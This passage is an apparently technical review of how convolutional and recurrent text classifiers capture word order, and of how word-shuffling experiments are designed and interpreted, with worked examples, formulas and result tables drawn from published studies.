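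In *Distant Supervision for Relation Extraction via Piecewise Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2015) split sentences at places that matter for relation extraction, the task of deciding what relation a sentence states between two named things, such as a company and its founder. The two names divide the sentence into three segments, and piecewise max pooling returns each filter's maximum in each segment. The network's 230 filters of width 3 therefore produce 690 numbers.

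Suppose a filter gives *the daughter of* a score of 5 and everything else 0. Global max pooling returns 5 for both *Ann, the daughter of Ruth, resigned* and *Ann met Ruth, the daughter of a judge*. Piecewise pooling, which takes separate maximums before, between and after the two names, returns 0, 5, 0 for the first sentence and 0, 0, 5 for the second. This difference is useful because the phrase is likely to describe how Ann is related to Ruth only when it falls between their names. Within each segment, the network still preserves word order only inside the filter windows.

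Zeng and colleagues also gave each word its distance from both names. In *Kojo Annan, the son of Kofi Annan*, the word *son* has distances of 3 and −2. Their networks with global pooling apparently received these distances too, but those with piecewise pooling still had higher precision over most of the range. They chose the size of each network by search and found that enlarging the one with global pooling didn't close the gap. This is better evidence for the value of position than most comparisons provide, though the labels came from matching sentences with a database and many were wrong. Piecewise pooling also needs two names to cut the sentence at, and a film review has no equivalent.

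### Local pooling and flattening

A network can also pool over small groups of neighbouring windows and pass the whole list of results to the classifier, which has a separate weight for each place in the list. Joining the results this way is called flattening. Pooling the example scores 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 in pairs gives 2, 0, 1, 0, and the review that mentions the acting first gives 1, 0, 2, 0. The only order information lost is the order of the two windows inside each pair. Marzban and Crick's network worked this way.

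The drawback is that the weights depend on exact positions. Adding *honestly* to the start of the first review changes the list to 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, and the score for *acting* moves from the third position to the fourth, where a different weight applies. The classifier has to learn the same phrase separately at every position where it can occur. The list must also have a fixed length, which requires padding short texts and cutting long ones.

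*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Conneau, Schwenk and colleagues, 2016) combines local pooling with k-max pooling in a network that reads characters instead of words. The network pads or cuts every text to 1,014 characters. Three local pooling steps, each taking the maximum of three neighbours and moving two places, reduce the length to about 128. The network then keeps the top 8 scores of each of its 512 filters, in their original order, and flattens them into 4,096 numbers. Three fully connected layers follow, so the network can combine the order of one filter's scores with the order of another's, which a linear classifier cannot do.

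They also tried k-max pooling in place of the local steps. With 29 convolution layers, k-max pooling had an error rate of 38.39% on Amazon reviews with five grades, against 37.00% for local max pooling. It did better only on the smallest datasets. A possible reason is that k-max pooling selects each filter's values from the whole text, so the same place in two filters' lists may refer to different parts of the text, while local pooling keeps the lists aligned.

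### Stacked and dilated convolutions

A second convolution layer takes the first layer's outputs, one vector per position, and applies filters to neighbouring vectors. If every layer has width $w$, each output of layer $l$ depends on

$$r = l(w-1) + 1$$

consecutive words. Four layers of width 3 cover 9 words. If global max pooling follows, the limit for one layer applies again with $r$ in place of $h$, so two texts with the same 9-word windows still get the same output.

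Depth also removes the limit on what one filter can express. A second-layer filter can add the outputs of a *not good* filter and a *very bad* filter, so a single score marks either unfavourable phrase wherever it occurs.

Widening the view by stacking is slow, and it doesn't save weights. With $d$ filters in every layer and $d$ numbers per word, four layers of width 3 have $12d^2$ weights, while one layer of width 9 has $9d^2$. Dilated convolution widens the view much faster by skipping inputs. A filter of width 3 with dilation 4 reads a position and the positions four places before and after it. Strubell, Verga and colleagues (2017), in *Fast and Accurate Entity Recognition with Iterated Dilated Convolutions*, double the dilation at each layer, so the width after $l$ layers is

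$$r = 2^{l+1} - 1$$

Four dilated convolution layers of width 3 cover 31 words, more than the average sentence of 23 words in a standard collection of news text. They have $12d^2$ weights, the same number as without dilation, while a single layer covering 31 words would have $31d^2$. The network skips no word because its first layer has dilation 1.

Strubell and colleagues found that simply adding layers caused overfitting, so they applied one small block of layers several times with the same weights. Their network was about as accurate as a bidirectional LSTM with a structured output layer, and ran more than 14 times as fast. But the task was tagging names in a sentence, with an output for every word and no global pooling, so the result doesn't show how much word order would survive if the network had to reduce a whole text to one vector.

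Conneau and colleagues tested the effect of depth on text classification, using eight datasets with 120,000 to 3.6 million training texts. Going from 9 to 29 layers lowered the error rate in almost every case, for example from 36.73% to 35.74% when classifying Yelp reviews into five grades with local max pooling. The layer sizes imply that each output of the 29-layer network before the final pooling depends on about 170 characters, or some 35 words.

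Johnson and Zhang (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization*, tested a one-layer word network with windows of only 3 or 5 words on the same eight datasets. Its error rates were lower than the deep network's best on seven of them, including 3.44% against 4.28% on Yelp Polarity. The exception was Amazon reviews with five grades, at 37.51% against 37.00%. On five-grade Yelp reviews, the word network had 45 million weights, about ten times as many as the deep network, because it learned weights for 30,000 words. It also didn't cut long texts. The comparison shows that a large vocabulary of words helped more on these tasks than a wide context over characters, but not that wider context is useless.

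### Padding and position embeddings

Padding adds blank positions before and after a text, so a filter can extend past either end. Kalchbrenner and colleagues call convolution without padding narrow and convolution with padding wide. For a text of $s$ words, a filter of width $h$ gives $s - h + 1$ scores in the narrow case and $s + h - 1$ in the wide one. In narrow convolution, the first word of a text appears only in slot 1, so a filter that detects praise in slot 3, like the Elec filters described above, would miss *excellent* at the start of a review.

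If padding has its own vector, a filter can also detect where the text begins and ends. Suppose a width-2 filter adds 1 for padding in slot 1 and 1 for *who* in slot 2, with a bias of −1. Its maximum output is 1 for questions that begin with *who* and 0 for questions like *what did the man who invented dynamite regret*. This information about order is useful on TREC, where the first word is a strong clue to the kind of answer, and global max pooling preserves it. The plot and acting reviews, however, both begin with *the* and end with *bad*, so padding doesn't help width-2 filters separate them.

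Johnson and Zhang add padding only so that the network treats words at the edges of a text like the others. They represent both padding and rare words with a vector of zeros, so a filter can't tell a rare word from the padding at the start of a text.

Image networks learn to use padding as a position signal without being designed to. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, found that padding with zeros leads these networks to encode absolute position, and that without padding they can't. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) found that position can survive even global pooling, because the network encodes it in which channels (the outputs of its different filters) respond. The filter for a question that begins with *who* encodes position in the same way, on a small scale. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) concludes that units tuned to padding probably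 exist in the vast majority of models trained with constant padding.

In text, the effect depends on depth. One layer of width 3 can detect an edge only from the two words nearest to it. With the four dilated layers described above and padding at every layer, each output reaches 15 words in each direction, so every position in a 20-word sentence is within reach of an edge.

Position embeddings put the position into the input directly. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017), which describes a convolutional network that turns one sequence into another, adds to each word's vector $x_i$ a learned vector $p_i$ for place $i$. In a text CNN, the score of window $i$ would then be

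$$F_i = \sum_{r=1}^{h} x_{i+r-1} \cdot f^{(r)} + \sum_{r=1}^{h} p_{i+r-1} \cdot f^{(r)} + b$$

The second sum doesn't depend on the words, so it acts as a bonus for the window's place in the text. If the bonus is 0.1 for the first window, 0.2 for the second, and so on, the plot and acting filter has a maximum of 2.1 when *plot* comes in the first window and 2.6 when it comes in the sixth. The two reviews then have different values after global max pooling. But a stronger word earlier in the text could also score 2.6, so the classifier needs several filters to tell these cases apart.

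Absolute positions also make a network sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) varied the amount of padding around texts given to fine-tuned classifiers based on the transformer GPT-2. The predicted class changed in 11,780 of 29,463 evaluations, or about 40%. Numbering only the real words, so that padding no longer shifted their positions, reduced this to one change. But five of the fifteen models then predicted the same class for every text, so their stability isn't useful. A text CNN with absolute positions would run the same risk if the padding came before the words.

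### Recurrent layers

A recurrent layer can preserve the order of the whole text, and can be combined with convolution in several ways. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *A C-LSTM Neural Network for Text Classification*, put the convolution first. Filters of width 3 turn the text into a sequence of window vectors, each with one number per filter. An LSTM reads the sequence from left to right, and the classifier uses its last state. They left out pooling because selecting scores from scattered places would break the sequence the LSTM needs. In principle, the last state can keep any information about word order that fits in it. Filters of width 3 alone did better than any other width or mixture of widths they tried.

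In the C-LSTM paper's tests, C-LSTM scored 94.6% on TREC and a plain LSTM scored 93.2%, a difference of seven questions out of 500. On SST-2, C-LSTM scored 87.8%, the plain LSTM 86.6% and a bidirectional LSTM 87.9%. The plain LSTM already has access to the full word order, so greater access to order can't explain C-LSTM's gains over it.

Recurrence comes first in the network of Lai, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, known as RCNN. One recurrent pass runs forwards and computes a left context for each word $w_i$ from the context and embedding $e$ of the word before it:

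$$c_l(w_i) = f\left(W^{(l)} c_l(w_{i-1}) + W^{(sl)} e(w_{i-1})\right)$$

A second, backward pass computes a right context $c_r(w_i)$. The network joins the left context, the word's embedding and the right context into one vector per word. A further layer transforms each vector, and max pooling takes the highest value in each dimension. Pooling still discards the position of each maximum, but every value can depend on the whole text, so two texts with the same windows can produce different outputs.

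Lai and colleagues compared RCNN with a text CNN on messages from newsgroups, sorted into four subjects, and varied the CNN's window width. These are macro-F1 scores on the test set:

| Network | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Text CNN, width 1 | 93.26 |
| Text CNN, width 3 | 94.28 |
| Text CNN, width 11 (its best) | 94.79 |
| Text CNN, width 19 | 94.42 |
| RCNN | 96.49 |

The width-1 network ignores order and is only 1.5 points behind the best CNN. RCNN adds another 1.7 points, which Lai and colleagues attribute to its longer context. On the five-grade version of the film review sentences, the gain was smaller, from 46.35% to 47.21%. The experiment can't show whether RCNN's advantage comes from word order or from letting each word's vector depend on what the rest of the text is about.

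Madasu and Rao designed SCARN (Sequential Convolutional Attentive Recurrent Network) after concluding that convolution over several words loses order. It has two subnetworks:

- In the first, 50 filters of width 1 (100 for longer texts) turn each word's embedding into a new vector, and an LSTM reads these vectors in order.
- In the second, another LSTM reads the original embeddings, and an attention layer forms a weighted sum of its outputs, with higher weights for the words that matter most in that text.

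The output layer receives both results joined. Madasu and Rao chose width 1 because it adapts each word to the task, as it did with *killer*, and leaves the sequence intact for the LSTM. This is a sensible division of work, but width 1 isn't needed to preserve word order, since C-LSTM's width-3 filters also keep the sequence intact for the LSTM.

The table shows their accuracies on MR, SST-2 and TREC, with the scores that Zhou and colleagues reported for the same kinds of network:

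| Network | MR | SST-2 | SST-2, Zhou and colleagues | TREC | TREC, Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 77.44 | 78.75 | 86.6 | 76.99 | 93.2 |
| C-LSTM | 76.47 | 78.31 | 87.8 | 90.40 | 94.6 |
| RCNN | 78.10 | 80.40 | | 79.60 | |
| SCARN | 79.64 | 82.26 | | 90.80 | |

SCARN has the highest accuracy of the four on all three datasets, but Madasu and Rao wrote all the baselines themselves, and some were weak. Their LSTM is 16 points below Zhou and colleagues' LSTM on TREC, and 10 points below a simple network in their own results that averages word vectors and so ignores word order. Their character-level CNN scored 50% on MR, no better than guessing. The gap from Zhou and colleagues' results on SST-2 is easier to explain, because Zhou and colleagues also trained on the labelled phrases. C-LSTM started from different pretrained embeddings than the others and had 676,651 weights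 against SCARN's 68,425, a disadvantage with a training set of 8,100 sentences. On MR, SCARN's lead over RCNN is about 26 of the 1,662 test sentences.

Even with perfect baselines, the comparison wouldn't isolate word order, because SCARN differs from each of them in several ways at once. Madasu and Rao also tested a variant that joins the width-1 outputs to the original embeddings and feeds both to one LSTM with attention. This variant receives the same word-order information as SCARN but scored 77.86% on MR, 1.8 points lower. That gap is larger than the one between SCARN and RCNN, and it can't come from a difference in order information.

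## How word-shuffling tests work and what they can show

Two network designs usually differ in more than the amount of word order they preserve, so a gap in accuracy between them is weak evidence about order. Shuffling tests get round this problem by keeping the design and changing the text. Taware, Varat and colleagues (2021), in *ShufText*, use a simple version, which comes down to four steps:

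1. Train a network on intact texts.
2. Run it on the test texts and keep those it classifies correctly.
3. Put the words of each of these texts in random order, without changing the label.
4. Run the network again and calculate the share of texts that keep their predicted label, which is the same-prediction rate.

For example, *When did Hawaii become a state* becomes *Hawaii state a When did become*. The prediction counts as unchanged if the network still classifies the question as numeric, the TREC type that includes dates.

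The two-filter network from the worked example depends strongly on word order. It classifies *the acting was not very good* as negative, but it gives that label to only about a third of the 720 possible orderings of those six words. For instance, it classifies *the acting was very good not* as positive because no window has *not* before *good*.

### Which texts to shuffle

Researchers can shuffle the training texts, the test texts or both, and each choice measures something different.

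| Training texts | Test texts | What the accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | The ordinary result, for comparison |
| Intact | Shuffled | How far the trained network's predictions depend on word order |
| Shuffled | Intact | How well the network handles normal text if it couldn't learn about order in training |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | How well this kind of network can do from the words alone |

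Shuffling only the test texts is the most direct way to find out whether a trained network uses word order, because the input changes while the weights stay the same. Taware and colleagues used this design, and *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) applied it to classifiers built on pretrained transformers.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Baseline Needs More Love*, instead shuffled the words of every training sentence and left the test texts intact. If a network trained this way does as well on normal text as one trained on the original sentences, the second network learned nothing useful from word order. Shen and colleagues chose an LSTM because it can use order. A network that can't would get the same results either way, apart from noise, whatever the task.

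Hessel and Schofield (2021), in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, shuffled both the training and test sets to test how well a pretrained transformer can classify from words alone. They reshuffled the training texts on every pass through the data, because the network could memorise the order of each text if it were shuffled only once. They also removed punctuation before shuffling, so the loss of punctuation may explain part of the gap between their shuffled and intact results.

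Madasu and Rao don't say whether they shuffled the training texts, the test texts or both in their experiment on window widths. They write that they repeated the experiment, which included training, with random word order, so they probably shuffled both. In that case, their accuracies show what a CNN can learn from scrambled text, but not whether filters trained on normal text depend on its order.

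A shuffle removes order information only if it differs unpredictably from text to text. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) draws one random rearrangement for each sentence length and applies it to every sentence of that length. Because the rearrangement is regular, a network could in principle learn it as if it were the word order of another language.

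### How much order a shuffle removes

Take a text of $n$ different words, which has $n-1$ pairs of neighbours. To find the chance that one pair survives a random shuffle, treat its two words as a single unit. There are then $(n-1)!$ arrangements, out of $n!$ for the separate words, so the pair survives with probability $1/n$. The average number of surviving pairs is

$$(n-1) \cdot \frac{1}{n} = \frac{n-1}{n}$$

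When n different words are shuffled at random, the expected number of original adjacent pairs that remain is (n − 1)/n. This is 0.83 for six words, 0.95 for 20 and 0.9975 for 400, so the average stays just under one however long the text is. *Distributions of successions of arbitrary multisets* (Kong, 2024) proves the formula as a special case and lists how many arrangements keep no pair at all. For ten words, the average length of a TREC question, 1,468,457 of the 3,628,800 arrangements keep none, or about 40%.

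Repeated words raise the average number of surviving pairs. If a text of $n$ words contains word $a$ $n_a$ times and word $b$ $n_b$ times, the pair *a b* occurs $n_a n_b / n$ times in an average shuffle. In *the plot was good but the acting was bad*, *the* and *was* both occur twice, and adding up the eight bigrams gives $15/9$, or about 1.67 surviving pairs. Most of the extra pairs in long reviews consist of common words. After a shuffle, a 400-word review with 20 uses of *the* and ten of *of* contains *of the* 0.5 times on average. If it also has four uses of *very* and five of *good*, it contains *very good* only 0.05 times on average.

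Shuffling a text almost never leaves a trigram intact. In a text of $n$ different words, the average number of trigrams that survive is $(n-2)/(n(n-1))$, or about 0.05 for 20 words. But a filter of width 3 can also respond to two words with another between them, so counting intact trigrams understates what it can still detect. For example, *not* ends up one or two places before *good* in about 10% of shuffles of a 20-word sentence, and in 30% of shuffles of a six-word sentence.

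Other rearrangements remove less order, or a different kind of order. Madasu and Rao also swapped neighbouring words, which turns *read book forget movie* into *book read movie forget*. The original pairs were *read book*, *book forget* and *forget movie*, and none of them remains. The same happens at any length, yet each word moves by only one place. Pham and colleagues cut sentences into blocks of one, two or three words and shuffled the blocks. The table compares these methods on a sentence of 18 different words:

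| Rearrangement | Neighbouring pairs kept, of 17 | Pairs two places apart kept, of 16 | Average number of places a word moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 0.9 | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Shuffle blocks of two | 9.9 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| Shuffle blocks of three | 12.8 | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| Swap neighbours | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Reverse the sentence | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Shuffling a text in larger blocks preserves more local order, but the words move almost as far as in a full shuffle. In *Local Structure Matters Most*, Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) use this difference to separate local order from position. They shuffle phrases of varying length to change positions while preserving a chosen amount of local order, and they flip neighbours to disrupt local order while keeping positions nearly the same.

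Swapping neighbouring words preserves some of the order that a filter of width 3 can detect. Words in odd positions move one place to the right and those in even positions move one place to the left, so words that were two places apart stay two places apart, in the same order. The worked example becomes *acting the not was good very*, which contains the window *not was good*. Filter 1 gives this window 4.0, compared with 4.3 for *not very good*. The pooled vector is $(4.0, 2.0)$, and the probability of "negative" rises from about 0.85 to 0.88, even though none of the original bigrams remain. A network that keeps its accuracy on this test may therefore still depend on word order.

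There are also graded shuffles. The 2026 paper on word-order learnability uses the Mallows model, which makes a rearrangement $\pi$ less likely the more swaps of neighbours it takes to undo it:

$$P(\pi) \propto e^{-\theta\, d(\pi)}$$

Here $d(\pi)$ is the smallest number of such swaps. With $\theta = 0$ every order is equally likely, while large positive values of $\theta$ leave the sentence nearly intact and large negative values nearly reverse it. For 18 words, $d$ is 9 after swapping the two words in each successive pair, 76.5 on average after a full shuffle, and 153 after a reversal.

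Some tests instead use grammar to choose which words to swap. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) swaps words with others that depend on them grammatically. Pham and colleagues swapped two random nouns, which turned a question about marijuana and lung cancer into *How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?* This swap changes the meaning but keeps the sentence grammatical, so garbled grammar can't explain an unchanged prediction.

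Testing a network that reads characters requires a different kind of shuffle, because most of its narrow windows lie inside words and shuffling whole words leaves them unchanged. When Clouâtre and colleagues turned *The scholar is typesetting* into *scholar typesetting is The*, their measure of shared character pairs was still 0.92, where 1 means identical.

### Accuracy, same-prediction rate and confidence

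Accuracy on shuffled texts can stay the same while many predictions change. Let $a$ be the accuracy on intact texts, $q$ the same-prediction rate and $r$ the share of originally misclassified texts that the network gets right after shuffling. Then

$$\text{accuracy on shuffled texts} = aq + (1-a)r$$

Suppose a network classifies 80% of texts correctly. After shuffling, it keeps 90% of its correct predictions and gets 40% of its former errors right. Its accuracy is still $0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80$, although 16% of the texts have switched between right and wrong. The same-prediction rate reflects only the half that switched from right to wrong.

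The same-prediction rate has its own drawback, because each network's rate comes from a different set of texts. For example, network A might classify 80 of 100 texts correctly and keep 72 of those predictions after shuffling, a rate of 90%. Network B might get the same 80 right and also keep 72 of them, but classify another 12 correctly and keep six of those, a rate of 78 out of 92, or 85%. The two networks have the same rate on the 80 texts they both get right, but B's lower overall rate makes it seem more sensitive to order. Comparing networks only on the texts they both get right would remove the problem.

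Rates from different datasets aren't directly comparable either. A network that guesses between two equally common labels keeps half of its predictions, and one that guesses among six keeps a sixth. Pham and colleagues therefore balanced the labels and rescaled the result as

$$s = \frac{100 - p}{100 - b}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy on the shuffled texts, all of which the network classified correctly when intact, and $b$ is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 0 means that no prediction changed, and 1 means that the network did no better than chance. If $p$ is 90%, $s$ is 0.20 with two labels and 0.12 with six. The balancing and other selection steps removed about a third of their data, so the scores describe relatively easy examples.

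Taware and colleagues also compared the probabilities the network assigned to its predictions before and after shuffling. They concede that a banking chatbot can hardly do better than treat *bank balance my what is* as a question about a balance, but they find it less obvious that the network should be highly confident in that answer. High confidence is weak evidence about word order, though, because ordinary training contains no garbled text that would teach a network to be less certain when the order is wrong.

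What a shuffling test shows also depends on the right answer for a shuffled sentence. Pham and colleagues expect a system that truly understands language to reject a shuffled sentence, or to do no better than chance if it has no way to reject one. This seems too strict for sentiment, since most people would call *and film moving a brilliant* praise. But shuffling can reverse the sentiment of some sentences. For example, *the film was good, not bad* can become *the film was bad, not good*, and a network that still predicts positive is wrong.

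### How many shuffles and training runs

One shuffle of a text may change the label a classifier gives it while another shuffle does not. For this reason, *What BERT is not* (2019), which tests how well the pretrained transformer BERT predicts missing words, reports the mean and standard deviation over 100 shuffles. Pham and colleagues averaged results over ten shuffles for each of three classifiers.

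On the standard test sets, results vary little from one random shuffle to another. If a network keeps 90% of its predictions on 500 texts after shuffling, the result of a single shuffle has a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points, and the average of ten shuffles has one of at most 0.4. More shuffles don't reduce the sampling error that comes from a small test set. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 85%, that error is about 1.6 points regardless of the number of shuffles.

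Shuffling the test texts ten times shows how one trained network behaves, but a claim about CNNs or LSTMs in general needs several trained networks of each kind. This matters most when a researcher shuffles the training texts, because the intact and shuffled results then come from separately trained networks. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues reported two text CNN runs on harmful prompts that differed by 2.9 points in macro-F1, as large as many of the effects a shuffling test might find. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021), Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues averaged over 32 random seeds.

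### A control that must show no effect

A text CNN with filters of width 1 and global max pooling ignores word order, so it is an exact control for a shuffling test. Once trained, it must give a text and all its shuffles the same probabilities, so its same-prediction rate must be 100%. If the results differ, the text and its shuffled version differ in something besides word order.

One likely cause is cutting texts to a fixed length. Madasu and Rao limited IMDB reviews to 400 words. If a program shuffles a longer review before cutting it, the network receives a random 400 of its words instead of the first 400. Dropout, which switches off random inputs during training, has a similar effect if it stays on during the test. The control can't detect every mistake. If the program shuffles the blank padding in with the words, the width-1 network's output doesn't change, but wider filters receive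 gaps between words.

When the training texts are shuffled too, the width-1 control measures noise. Two width-1 networks that start with the same weights and see the training texts in the same order would learn identical weights from intact and shuffled words if dropout did not switch off different words in each run. Madasu and Rao included width 1 in their experiment, so any gap between their intact and shuffled results at that width shows how large a difference can arise by chance or from the way the program handles the texts.

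Reversing a text is an exact control for bow-convolution at every window width. Each window keeps the same words in reverse order, so the scores don't change if both ends have the same padding. A full shuffle changes which words share a window, so the network may still respond to it.

### What a small or a large drop can mean

If shuffling the words in the test texts hardly lowers accuracy, the network may be unable to represent word order, it may not have learned to use it, or the task may not have required it. If accuracy falls sharply, the network may have used word order, or the unfamiliar word sequences may have caused errors. Telling apart the possible explanations for either result takes another experiment.

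| Drop | Possible explanation | Further experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | The network can't represent the order that the shuffle changed | Train the same design on a task where order decides the label | It does no better than chance |
| Small | It could represent order but didn't learn to use it | The same task, and a comparison with order-sensitive networks on the original task | It learns the order task, and another network gains from order on the original one |
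| Small | The task doesn't reward order | Train order-free baselines on the original task | They match the best order-sensitive networks |
| Large | The network used order that helps with the task | Train the same design on shuffled texts and test it on shuffled texts | Its accuracy stays well below the result for intact texts |
| Large | Unfamiliar sequences upset the network | The same retraining | Its accuracy recovers almost completely |

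Taware and colleagues' second experiment resembles the first test in the table. They shuffled some of the training texts, gave them a separate label and trained the networks again. A width-1 network must fail at this task because it gives a shuffled text the same label as the intact one, so if it labels the intact text correctly, it gets the shuffled one wrong. An ordinary text CNN whose filters cover several words doesn't have this limitation, but it has to learn the new label alongside the old ones from limited data. Failure would therefore show that it didn't learn to recognise shuffled text, though it might still be able to.

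Pham and colleagues tested grammaticality judgement, a task known to need word order, and their classifiers fell to about chance on it after shuffling. This shows that the test can detect a dependence on order. However, the drop is a little misleading as a measure of error, because shuffling a grammatical sentence usually makes it ungrammatical, and a network that then correctly labels it ungrammatical is marked wrong.

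Order-free baselines include the width-1 CNN and the models by Shen and colleagues that directly take the average or maximum of the word embeddings. If a baseline matches the order-sensitive networks, none of those networks gained from word order on that task, though a better network, or the same one with more data, might. Pham and colleagues tried to test this by first training a transformer to recognise sentences in which two random words had been swapped, then training it on the original task. If the first step raises accuracy, word order was useful for the task in a way that ordinary training missed.

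The unfamiliar-sequence explanation comes up wherever researchers scramble a model's inputs to see which ones matter. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that such methods are flawed because they force a model to extrapolate, or make predictions for inputs unlike its training data. According to the subtitle of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), measuring importance "Requires at least One More Model". In a text CNN, shuffling a sentence can create word windows that were absent from training, so training may never have corrected their scores. The same may be true of the high-scoring nonsense phrases that Jacovi and colleagues found.

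The extra model makes it possible to split the drop in two. Write $A_{II}$ for the accuracy with intact training and test texts, $A_{IS}$ for intact training and shuffled test texts, and $A_{SS}$ for both shuffled. Then

$$A_{II} - A_{IS} = (A_{II} - A_{SS}) + (A_{SS} - A_{IS})$$

Suppose a network scores 88% on the original text and 70% on shuffled text, and a network retrained on shuffled text scores 86%. Retraining recovers 16 of the 18 points lost to shuffling. The other 2 points are what word order adds on this task for this kind of network. A researcher who saw only the 18-point drop might conclude that the task depends heavily on order.

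Those 16 points may not all come from unfamiliar sequences. A network may learn to rely on *not good* in a review that also contains *disappointing*. Shuffling breaks up that phrase, while a network trained on shuffled texts learns to use *disappointing* instead. The first network used word order even though the task didn't require it.

Whitammer and colleagues tested the unfamiliarity explanation without retraining the classifier. They put a text's words in random order, then repeatedly cut the sequence into pieces and rearranged them, keeping a change when the language model GPT-2 assigned the result a higher probability. The classifier then received fluent text whose order came only from the words and what GPT-2 had learned about English. This recovered most of the accuracy lost to shuffling on most of their tasks. They concluded that the classifiers needed a familiar order but that the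 order itself carried little information.

Using GPT-2 to find the most probable order for a set of words can't recover a distinction that depended only on their original order. *The scared mouse chased the hungry cat* and *The hungry cat chased the scared mouse* contain the same words, so GPT-2 must produce the same sentence for both. Pairs like this are the cleanest test of whether a trained network uses order. Both sentences are fluent, so unfamiliar word sequences can't explain a change in the prediction. If the label depends on who chased whom, a network that ignores order gets one of the two wrong.

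## Results of shuffling words for CNNs and LSTMs

An LSTM can represent the order of a whole text, while a text CNN mostly represents the order inside its windows, so one might expect shuffling to hurt an LSTM more. Madasu and Rao state in their introduction that LSTMs perform worst on shuffled text because random ordering harms the sequential learning they rely on, but the experiment they describe involves only CNNs. Evidence about LSTMs has to come from other work, and only a few studies run the same test on both kinds of network.

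### CNNs at every window width

Madasu and Rao trained CNNs on the MR film review sentences, capped at 30 words, with window widths from one word up to the full sentence. They tested normal word order, random order, and neighbouring words swapped, then repeated the experiment on SST-2 and on 10,000 sentences labelled as subjective or objective. Their accuracy curves for normal and random order were nearly the same, and the gap shrank as the windows widened, until it disappeared at full sentence length. They conclude that CNNs don't fully use word order and become less able to capture it as the windows get wider.

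They support this by comparing a width-7 CNN on normal text with a width-1 CNN on shuffled text, and the two were about equally accurate. A width-1 CNN ignores word order, so apart from chance it would have done as well on normal text. The comparison therefore shows that seven-word windows were no better than single words on MR. This has little to do with shuffling, and it doesn't show how widths of 3 to 5, which Kim used, compare with single words.

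The gap probably disappears at full width because wide filters are hard to train, and its disappearance is not evidence that convolution can't represent order. A 30-word filter can represent more about word order than any narrower one, but it has 9,000 weights, and without extra padding each of the 8,100 training sentences provides only one window for training them.

The gap may also be small because word order matters little for classifying these sentences. In Madasu and Rao's own results on MR, an LSTM scored 77.44% and a network that ignores order by averaging the word vectors scored 75.69%, a difference of 29 of the 1,662 test sentences. The LSTM led by 0.9 points on the subjectivity sentences and was 2.5 points behind the averaging network on SST-2. Since an LSTM can use the order of the whole sentence and still gains little from it, a CNN's small gain may not be due to a limitation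 of the CNN.

They also point out that CNNs on shuffled text still did better than a bag of words, which scored 64.32% on MR, and infer that the filters learn something valuable besides order. The bag of words is the wrong baseline for this inference because it has to learn the meaning of every word from the 8,100 training sentences, while the CNNs start from embeddings learned on a huge collection of text. The averaged word vectors start from the same embeddings, so their score of 75.69% is the right baseline. The bag-of-words score also looks suspiciously low, since the same kind of model reached 80.5% on SST-2, which also consists of sentences from film reviews.

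The training sentences were probably shuffled as well as the test sentences. If so, the small gap shows only that CNNs of this kind can do nearly as well without word order.

### LSTMs trained on shuffled text

Shen and colleagues did measure an LSTM. They shuffled only the training texts.

| Dataset | Trained on normal text | Trained on shuffled text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 72.78% | 72.89% | +0.11 |
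| SNLI (inference) | 78.02% | 77.68% | −0.34 |
| Yelp Polarity (sentiment) | 95.11% | 93.49% | −1.62 |

The changes on Yahoo and SNLI are too small to matter. On SNLI, the 0.34-point change amounts to about 33 of some 9,800 test pairs. On Yelp, accuracy fell by only 1.62 points, but this raised the error rate by a third, from 4.89% to 6.51%. That is more than 600 additional errors on 38,000 test reviews, far more than the random choice of test reviews would explain.

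Shen and colleagues quote two reviews that the LSTM classified correctly only when it was trained on unshuffled text. One is negative but contains *friendly*, *nice*, *great* and *likes*. Its criticism of the restaurant is in phrases like *is just okay* and *not great*. These are two or three words long, so a text CNN with ordinary filters could use them as well as an LSTM can.

On Yelp, the LSTM trained on shuffled text was about as accurate as Shen and colleagues' order-free models, which take the average of the word embeddings (93.59%) or join the average and the maximum (93.76%). They infer that the LSTM's advantage over these models comes from word order. This is plausible, but shuffling also separates words that belong together. Another of their models averages the embeddings within each short window, which discards the order of words inside it, and then takes the maximum over the windows.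 It scored 95.81%, slightly more than the LSTM on normal text. Some of the accuracy the LSTM lost may therefore be due to losing information about which words were near each other, rather than about their order.

The SNLI result is weaker than it looks because the LSTM in the shuffling test was weak. It scored 78.0% on normal text, while another LSTM in the same paper scored 80.6% and the best order-free model scored 83.8%. Since the tested LSTM did worse than an order-free model, its score isn't evidence that it can use word order well, and shuffling would be expected to lower its accuracy only a little.

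Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, ran the same test with stronger networks for natural language inference (NLI), the task in SNLI. Both networks, ESIM and DR-BiLSTM, read the two sentences with bidirectional LSTMs and use attention to match words between them. DR-BiLSTM modifies ESIM so that its reading of each sentence depends on the other. Nie and colleagues also trained a version of each network with the recurrent layers replaced by layers that process every word separately. Besides SNLI they used MNLI, a similar dataset with sentences from many genres. MNLI has one test set from the same genres as the training pairs and another from different genres. All the test sentences were in normal order.

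| Network and test set | Normal training | Shuffled training | Recurrent layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM, SNLI | 88.17% | 86.79% | 82.37% |
| ESIM, MNLI, same genres | 76.16% | 73.70% | 68.98% |
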